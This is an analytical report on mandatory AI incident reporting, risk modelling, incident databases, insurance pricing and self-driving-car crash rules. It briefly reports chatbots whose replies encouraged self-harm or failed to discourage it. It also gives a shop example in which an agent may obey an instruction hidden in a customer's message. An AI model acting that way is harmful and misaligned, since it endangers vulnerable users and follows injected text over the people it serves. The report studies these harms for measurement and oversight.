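# Compulsory reporting of AI incidents: whether it would improve risk modelling, and who should require it

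## What is an AI incident, and how does it enter a risk model?

AI incident reporting means recording events in which artificial intelligence systems cause harm, or nearly cause it, so that others can learn from them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long kept such records. The main public collections for AI are newer and contain less information. The researcher Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports. Laws in a few places, including the European Union and California, also require some companies to report the most serious incidents to an authority.

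People who estimate the risks of AI have little data about actual harm, and one view is that the data will improve only if regulators require its collection. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) come close to that view. They call loss data the foundation of any insurance market and conclude that some mandatory disclosure "will likely be necessary", because developers will not volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation.

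Others propose milder measures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal incident database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) proposes that governments begin with security incidents alone, and speaks well of a bill in Congress that starts with voluntary reporting.

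Nobody in this group thinks the present data is good enough, but they disagree about the word "only" in the claim. The claim also assumes that better incident data would make risk estimates more accurate, which should be tested separately. Whether it does depends on what counts as an incident and where incidents are used in a risk estimate.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition or flaw that could lead to an incident. Suppose a shop's AI customer-service agent can pay refunds with no upper limit. The missing limit is a hazard. If the agent orders a $100,000 refund on a $100 purchase and the bank blocks the transfer, the shop has had a near miss. If the transfer goes through, the shop has had an incident.

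The OECD's definition of an incident covers only harm that has occurred. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it requires that an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. Because the harm need only be alleged, an accusation is enough for an entry. The blocked refund would qualify for the database but not under the OECD's definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm. Statutes mostly use narrower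 categories, such as the "serious incident" of the EU AI Act.

The definition of an incident affects what a reporting duty could achieve. Established high-risk industries formally monitor near misses as part of their safety systems, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Trout and colleagues expect companies to keep near misses to themselves, and a duty that covers only realised harm would not require companies to disclose them.

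Even with an agreed definition, it can be unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to treat harm from one model that falls on many people. A trial by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, shows how much the method of counting can matter. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Most of the 12 described a single person or a safety test, but three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least five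 thousandfold, almost entirely because of the composite accounts.

Analysts need three more terms to turn events into statistics. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that is recorded.

### Where the data enters a risk model

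A risk model is a structured estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. The scheme goes back to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who described risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet and colleagues insist on both parts, because numbers alone don't give a full picture of the risk and cost-benefit analysis isn't possible without them.

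Risk modellers can use incident data to estimate an event's baseline frequency and the size of the loss, to update estimates that began as expert opinion, and to check past predictions. Three methods now in use or under development show how much each of these uses depends on the incident record.

The baseline matters most in the scenario-based method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method calculates risk by multiplying how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm that follows. Modellers first choose scenarios and break each one into parts that an expert can estimate. They estimate these parts for a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They then pick indicators of what AI adds, mostly scores on capability tests, and ask experts how a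 given score would change each baseline number. A simulation combines the estimates.

A risk model for cyberattacks multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per successful attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups make 50 attempts each, and that an attack has three stages with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%. Then 2% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, which makes 20 successful attacks a year. If each does $1 million of damage, the baseline risk is $20 million a year. If AI assistance raises the success rate of the last stage from 10% to 20%, the risk doubles to $40 million. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single numbers and draw from them repeatedly to estimate the probability that yearly damage will exceed a given sum.

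They take the baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and an expert in the field reviews it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method, adds threat intelligence, the information that security firms and agencies gather about attackers. To test whether expert review catches errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with better records than most.

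These baseline records describe attacks without AI. Records of AI incidents would belong at the later stage, where the modellers estimate what AI adds, but Murray and colleagues don't use them there. They judge AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and point out that reports about existing systems may not show how new ones behave. A reporting duty could fix the scarcity, but it could do much less about the differences between existing and new systems.

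Insurers need the size of losses as well as their frequency, and according to CSIS they lack both for AI. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the price of a policy:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk that one fault will affect many customers at once. Suppose the shop's agent holds a million conversations a year and makes a mistake in one of every 100,000, each costing $2,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. With a profit margin of 20% and the adjustments set to one, the premium is $25,000. If the true rate of mistakes is twice as high, the insurer pays out an average of $40,000 a year and loses $15,000 on the policy.

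Trout and colleagues would estimate severity from claims, incident records, and the known cost of similar mishaps without AI, such as a data breach or bad financial advice. Public databases are little help because they rarely if ever give a cost in dollars. Red teaming, in which testers try to break a system on purpose, can indicate how bad the worst case might be. To estimate probability, Trout and colleagues would have insurers rely for now on performance evaluations, which count failures in a simulated deployment.

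They also prefer tests because they expect actuarial tables built from past losses to lag behind AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone, they write, doubles roughly every four months. This is in tension with their description of loss data as the foundation of insurance, but the two can be reconciled, because the cost of a leaked customer file changes slowly from one generation of models to the next, while how often agents leak one may change within months. Incident data should therefore stay useful longer for estimating severity than for estimating frequency, and reports that arrive a year late will be of limited use for estimating frequency.

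*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, whose strength is updating. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states, with a probability for each. For example, the quality of an AI-written phishing message might be amateur or expert-level. Each arrow shows that the state of one node changes the probabilities at another. When new evidence arrives at one node, an algorithm revises the probabilities across the network. This helps when the steps of an attack are correlated. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps ignores that link. The drawback is that a large network needs a great many conditional probabilities, which have to come from data or experts.

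Where data is sparse, Jackson and colleagues start from expert judgement and weight it as if it were a sample. If an expert puts the success rate of AI-written phishing messages at 10%, and the modellers give that opinion the weight of 50 observations, it counts as 5 successes in 50 attempts. If field data then adds 45 successes in 150 attempts, the estimate rises to 50 in 200, or 25%.

The accuracy of the updated estimate depends on the record. Victims are more likely to notice a successful attack than a message that everyone ignored. Suppose the record holds every success but only half of the failures. Then 45 of 255 actual attempts succeeded, or about 18%. The expert's guess was too low, but the update has raised the estimate above the true rate. More data with the same bias would raise it further.

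Modellers can also use past records to check their predictions. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly figures for actual harm show no such increase, the modellers know they have something to review. Insurers routinely check their flood predictions against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, describes why such checks are hard for AI. Sources disagree widely about how much damage an incident did. Records often show that an event took place without showing what the AI system contributed, and the common registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not note AI's part. There are also no records against which to check predictions of catastrophes that have never happened.

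According to the same workshop, risk models draw on experiments, historical records and expert judgement, but the experts also rely on the first two. Without earlier data to calibrate on, they struggle to give informed estimates. Poor incident data therefore weakens even models that appear not to use it.

### Why more records need not mean more danger

All of these uses require a rate or a cost, and a public database offers a count. Mengesha and colleagues explain what stands between them. A raw count mixes together how much people use AI systems, how often harm occurs per unit of use, and how readily anyone observes and reports it. As an equation:

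recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting rate

Consider an imaginary AI service over two years.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Incident rate | 5 per million | 2.5 per million | × ½ |
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 100 | × 2 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 20 | × 4 |

The number of records has quadrupled, even though each use of the service has become half as risky. A newspaper that saw only the last line would report a surge in danger. The number of people harmed has still doubled, because use has quadrupled. A regulator who cares about total harm and an insurer who prices each conversation could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same service.

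Exposure figures alone do not give the analyst the correct trend. Dividing records by uses gives 0.5 per million in both years, so harm per use appears unchanged. Because the reporting rate doubled, the analyst's estimate of the trend is too high by the same factor of two. Had the reporting rate stayed at 10%, year two would have produced 10 records, or 0.25 per million, and the analyst would have found the true halving without knowing the reporting rate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a constant bias cancels out when one year is divided by another. They estimate exposure and harm separately, treat the database count as a lower bound on harm, and decline to classify a trend when the evidence is too weak. The imaginary service would fall into their "mitigating" category, in which exposure grows while harm per unit of exposure declines.

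The equation implies that a new reporting duty spoils comparison with earlier years before it improves anything. Suppose a duty takes effect in year three and raises the reporting rate from 20% to 80%, while use and incident rate stay the same. The service still has 100 incidents, but the record now holds 80 of them instead of 20. Records quadruple again, this time with no change in the service. Modellers would need several years under a stable rule to recover a trend. The equation also assumes that every record is a real incident and appears only once, which is optimistic for a database that accepts allegations.

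### Completeness, detail and comparability

A reporting duty could improve the data in three respects, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

Completeness, or the reporting rate, is the share of incidents that gets recorded. Most advocates of compulsory reporting have this measure in mind. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) observes that the databases it examines depend on voluntary reports and offer no reward for them, and that companies may hold back for fear of exposing private data. Incidents are therefore likely to be under-reported. For a risk model, however, a high reporting rate matters less than a known or steady one. A record that reliably captures 30% of incidents supports better trend estimates than one that drifts between 50% and 80%. Completeness matters most where events are rare, because losing two cases out of three may leave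 nothing to analyse.

Detail means what a report reveals about how the incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor lack activity logs, system descriptions and information about the tools an agent used, because they draw on news articles. In the shop example, a journalist could learn that the agent overpaid a customer. The log would show whether the agent misread the order, obeyed an instruction that the customer had hidden in a message, or called the payment tool twice. A modeller needs this information to identify which step of a scenario failed, and an insurer needs it to determine whether the shop or the company that built the underlying model was at fault. For this purpose, a modest number of well-documented cases may be more useful than a long list of headlines, provided that nobody selected the cases because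 they were flattering.

Comparability means that reports from different companies, countries and years describe the same kind of thing in the same terms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes mandatory standardised disclosure as a possible first step towards it, and suggests a shared classification of incidents and facts about the deployment, such as whether anyone audited the system beforehand. A reporting duty could also reduce comparability if each jurisdiction writes its own definition, because companies will then produce several sets of records that cannot be added together. Sidhu and colleagues already find such inconsistency across existing frameworks.

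A company could report every incident, attach full logs and follow a common template without disclosing its exposure, such as how many conversations its system had held. Mengesha and colleagues find that for most types of AI harm, figures for deployment and use either do not exist or are not public, so they estimate exposure from censuses, surveys and other partial sources. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will get exposure data from the model providers, who can already count their customers' calls to a model.

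## What do public records of AI incidents show, and what do they miss?

Researchers mostly get counts of AI incidents from three public collections, which are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. None records how much people use the systems involved, so none is enough by itself to calculate an incident rate. Three analyses from 2026 try to supply the missing usage figures from other sources. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, is a co-author of all three.

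### How the collections grow

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to publish. Most submissions are news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching for incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that, as of May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of the 657 incidents on file. By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1618, according to a roundup by Atherton (2026).

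The OECD's monitor uses software instead of contributors. It takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. By the OECD's count, the monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026 and about 18,935 by November. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count a story that returns to the news a week later as a second incident.

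Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC accepts public submissions and reviews them before publication, but it also includes controversies. Its 905 entries in May 2024 included Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, and scientific journals' publication of papers with AI-written introductions. The second would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

The OECD's monitor is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but much of the difference comes from repetition and from its inclusion of hazards. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries when they ran their self-harm search on the monitor for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. They found six in the AI Incident Database, using a slightly wider measure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and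 colleagues, 2025) built a set of 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It left out the OECD's monitor because no human reviews the monitor's entries and its definition is broader.

Human editing also distorts the record. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton explains that some were recent and others came from working through older reporting. One cluster came from a concentrated collection of news from Kosovo. A jump in new entries may therefore reflect what the editors were reading that month. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the database's yearly totals and warns that those for past years keep changing too.

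### Which incidents get through

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Nobody has measured how many incidents pass each filter, but the losses compound. As an illustration, if four out of five passed each one, about a quarter would reach the database, and if half did, fewer than one in sixty would.

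Some incidents are much more likely than others to reach the public record. A fatal collision involving a self-driving car has an obvious victim and machine, and a regulator investigates it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. No one person harmed has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Errors by AI agents can go unnoticed altogether because, as Trout and colleagues point out, an agent that goes wrong often doesn't crash but carries on, producing plausible but mistaken work.

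Slow harms are also hard to record, because both collections that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. A gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots, for example, has no date or triggering event, so it is unlikely to appear in either.

The records are also geographically uneven. In May 2024 the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times supplied more reports to the AI Incident Database than any other outlets, and AIAAIC listed the United States as the only country for 47% of its entries. These figures don't show how much of the US share is due to Americans' heavy use of AI and how much to heavy news coverage.

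The entries that do get in lack much of what a risk modeller needs. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* finds only six data fields shared by the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. Neither database has enough detail to establish an incident's cause or judge its severity. When Li and colleagues sorted their 499 incidents by type of harm, they assumed the worst case wherever an entry left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed. One entry concerned a chatbot that persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to map the kinds of harm that generative AI can cause, but loss figures based on it would be misleading because some of the losses may never have occurred.

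### Counting harmful conversations

Mengesha and colleagues try to work around these gaps by defining the question before they look at any data. Each question must specify who or what is at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period covered. In the self-harm trial, the opportunity is a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is a reply that encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it.

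A language model read the title, description and named parties of each entry in the AI Incident Database, assessed whether the entry matched the question, and estimated the lowest and highest number of harms it represented. A script then added up the estimates. The total was 2 for the two entries from 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the 12 from 2025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the companion platform Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The OpenAI statement and the review account for nearly all of the increase.

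The OpenAI statement is poor evidence for this question because it counts users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Each gave the chatbot an opportunity to do harm, but we can't tell from the count how often it did any. The comparison with 2024 also falls short of the method's own standard, since the published procedure tells the script to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches. The increase from 2 to at least 10,014 mostly reflects organisations publishing aggregate figures in 2025.

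Mengesha and colleagues use these totals only as lower bounds. For their main estimate, they started from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, took the US share, and scaled it up to cover other chatbots. They then applied figures from an October 2025 OpenAI update, which reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The update also included grades for successive models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers inferred from these grades that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

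| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |
| Lower bound from the database | 2 | 10,014 | |

If these estimates are roughly right, the AI Incident Database recorded two of about 2.4 million cases in 2024. For 2025, even the top of the database's range is about a thirty-sixth of the estimate. The database's figures provide valid lower bounds, but these are far too low to narrow the estimates. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds have little effect on their results at current levels of reporting.

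The estimate suggests that the problem is growing overall while each conversation becomes safer. But it rests on many assumptions, most of which come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its newer models behave better. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to competitors and to months before the company had measured anything. The grades come from conversations that OpenAI selected as challenging, so the share of bad replies in ordinary use may well be lower. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures. It gave a 59% weight to use rising while harm per conversation fell and 10% to both rising, and left the rest unclassified.

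Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams. They had no usable measure of exposure, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. The AI Incident Database contained one matching cyberattack in the first year and two in the second.

### Deepfakes and public attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* attempts a statistical correction. It uses the 296 deepfake incidents that the AI Incident Database lists between March 2017 and September 2025 to examine whether incidents rose faster than expected, given public attention and the spread of deepfake tools.

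Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they needed a substitute for exposure. On GitHub, a site where programmers share software, users can give a project a star. The researchers added up the stars of eight well-known tools for faking faces and voices, and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. For public attention they used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". They also raised the counts for the last four months, for which reports were still arriving. A regression then predicted the number of incidents in each month from the stars, the searches and a smooth trend over time. What interested them was the gap between the record and the prediction:

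excess risk = log(recorded incidents) − log(predicted incidents)

If the model predicts four incidents and the database has eight, the excess is log 2, or about 0.69. If the database has four, the excess is zero. An algorithm that searches for lasting shifts in the signal's average found the main one in March 2022. From then until the data ended 43 months later, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. On this reading, the risk rose about a year before the raw counts could have shown it, and a regulator would value that much warning.

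However, the date depends on the settings of the analysis. When the algorithm divides the series into three periods, the rise begins in March 2022, but with five it begins in January 2023, as it does in the raw counts. When the researchers reran the analysis with different rates of decay for the stars, the break fell in September 2021 or February 2022. They connect the March 2022 break with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they say that Roop set off the viral spread of 2023. The estimated effect of public attention is large but not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much of the distortion the correction removes.

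The signal rises from a low level to a higher one under all of these settings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its date. The level since then is uncertain. In the five-period version, the adjusted signal falls almost to its long-run mean in 2025 because the number of stars grew so quickly, even though the database lists about 13 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period. The researchers leave open whether the risk has eased or stars have simply grown faster than incidents. Stars are also a poor measure of use, since one person with one tool can make a single fake or ten thousand.

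They therefore describe their results as patterns of reporting relative to the availability of tools, and do not claim to measure risk per use. For self-driving cars, the same approach produced results that barely agreed with California's compulsory collision records.

Such caution can disappear when a finding is reported outside the research community. Four days after Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The "study" was the database's blog post about news stories it had collected, so the Guardian's report was based on earlier news coverage.

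### Incidents against usage

Trout and colleagues offer the broadest of the three measures, which compares an index of incidents for generative AI as a whole with an index of its use. The incident index averages four series that run from 2023 to 2025. One comes from the AI Incident Database, one counts lawsuits, and two come from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which include content removals, banned accounts and reports to a US child-protection organisation. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which they count twice.

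Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so each year incidents doubled and usage rose to about 4.5 times its previous level. At those rates, two years multiply incidents by about 4 and usage by about 20.

change in ratio = 4 ÷ 20.25 ≈ 0.20

In 2025, the index values were 3.77 for incidents and 19.26 for usage, so the ratio of incidents to usage was roughly 80% lower than in 2023.

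To check whether the result depended on one source, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception excluded both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the company disclosures, which have large gaps in 2023. With any single series removed, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its starting value.

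These tests guard against one bad series, but not against a bias shared by several. The ratio of recorded incidents to usage equals the incident rate multiplied by the reporting rate, so a fall in either will lower it. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database has grown as AI failures have become routine and less newsworthy. If the overall reporting rate halved over the two years, the 80% fall in the ratio would mean that the true incident rate fell by 60%. If the reporting rate fell by 80%, the incident rate did not change.

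Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports fell by only about 12% relative to messages. The combined index implies a fall of more than half in an average year. The OpenAI figure may understate the improvement, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations. Even so, the difference between the two estimates shows that the size of the fall depends strongly on what the analyst counts.

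Trout and colleagues warn that three yearly data points cannot formally establish a trend, and that several series lack figures for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harms with attempts that a company blocked and allegations in lawsuits. Most of the usage figures describe consumers, while the insurance they want concerns businesses, whose failures seldom become public. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of losses, and they think the worst losses are getting larger.

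The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the findings, carried out the analysis as part of a report that makes the case for a large AI insurance market. A finding that AI is becoming more reliable helps that case. The report's other contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The published method and long list of caveats make the work easier to check, but nobody without a stake in the market has produced a comparable index.

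### How far public data can carry an estimate

Public records can show that a type of harm exists and give a minimum estimate of how often it occurs. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound. Their argument is convincing for deaths and injuries that someone has checked individually, but less so for a figure like 10,014, which depends on how a language model interpreted a general statement.

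The data can sometimes also indicate a broad trend. Both the self-harm estimate and the insurance index suggest that total harm has grown while harm per use has fallen. Their agreement is only modest evidence, because both rely on OpenAI's disclosures and on the number of people who use ChatGPT. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but that could just as easily be because journalists are writing more about other AI topics.

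A broad direction does not give an insurer a rate or cost for setting prices. Trout and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion from their index, that premiums should depend on how much a customer uses AI as well as on its revenue or headcount.

More incident reports would help fill some of these gaps, such as the cause and cost of individual failures, but would do little to measure harms that are too private or too common to report one by one. For those harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Their self-harm estimate depended on how many users raised the subject and how often the chatbot replied badly. OpenAI had published figures on both, but by May 2026 Google had not disclosed what share of Gemini's users have such conversations. A reporting duty that covered only individual incidents would not require Google to do so.

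## What did compulsory reporting reveal about self-driving cars and medical AI?

Self-driving cars offer the most direct test of whether a reporting duty produces better data about AI. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions, and the federal government added a national duty in 2021. Researchers can compare these reports with records compiled from news coverage of the same technology, and check whether the reports provide the rates that risk models need. US makers of medical devices, including those that use AI, also have to report harm, but their reports are far less useful for calculating rates.

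### The vehicle-reporting rules

A company that tests self-driving cars on California's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its cars' autonomous mileage once a year, or face penalties. The collision rule covers any death, injury or property damage, however small. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that many of the collision reports therefore concern extremely minor incidents, which a human driver would not have to report to the police.

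On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed its rules for autonomous vehicles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls this the most significant update since 2018. The new rules expand collision reporting and require data on vehicle miles, system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Hard braking usually harms nobody, so the data on it are close to a record of near misses. The exact requirements depend on a company's permit and on whether the car needs a driver. The state's requirements overlap with the federal ones, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

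The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to require companies to report crashes, and has amended it three times. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while a human driver must watch the road. The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

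NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. A company must report such a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed a tow. The company reports less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is probably $1,000 or less, it must report the crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something.

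The deadline runs from when a company hears of a crash, even if it has not verified the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order lasts three years, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

Compulsory reporting takes companies fairly little time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that they will file about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving and 3,700 on driver assistance, at two hours each. With updates, the total is 19,208 hours a year, which is about what ten full-time employees would work, across the whole industry. An industry group and the Texas transport department raised concerns about the estimate, but NHTSA kept it.

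### News records against compulsory records

California's collision reports make it possible to check how well news coverage tracks what happens on the road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares them with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. In the months covered by both records, the database held 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The database was also much slower, with an average delay of 170 days between an event and its report.

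The two series hardly moved together. Their Pearson correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The news count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in collisions (0.123 squared is 0.015). Slow reporting could have hidden a stronger link, so the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with a two-month shift, and none of the shifted correlations was statistically significant.

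The researchers then used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic. The phases depend on how high the count is and whether it is rising, and they include "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Two unrelated series with the same mix of phases would agree in 9.7% of months by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the records achieve:

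kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By this measure, a regulator who relied on news reports would have learned almost nothing about which phase the official record showed.

However, some of the disagreement comes from the design. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the method automatically labels such months "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV record had at least one collision in every month, so it could never receive that label. In the other 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, which is still poor, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

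The sources also count different kinds of events. The DMV receives reports of minor scrapes by test cars in California. The AI Incident Database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision. A news database could capture every serious crash and still correlate weakly with a count of mostly minor scrapes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore shows that news reports cannot replace a collision count, but it does not measure what share of serious crashes the news missed.

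The paper also contains two inconsistencies. It gives the comparison period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. It also gives the DMV's monthly range as 0 to 22 collisions but states that every month had at least one. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, though neither inconsistency is likely to hide a strong correlation.

The researchers used California's mileage reports to estimate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, while the raw count stayed flat. They infer that growth in driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. But the decline is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the rate had no trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The researchers also appear to have divided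 incidents reported in the news, not collisions reported to the DMV, by the official mileage, so changes in news coverage could distort the rate.

The researchers conclude that statistical models need help from human experts. They identify three turning points in California from the database's reports alone: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the first involving its rival Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 crash that led Cruise to withdraw. Their conclusion is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test of expert judgement.

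### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Researchers have obtained much better estimates by combining compulsory crash reports with mileage. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then read the companies' descriptions and narrowed these to 736 by excluding events on private property, events that were not crashes, crashes in which a human was driving, and two events whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

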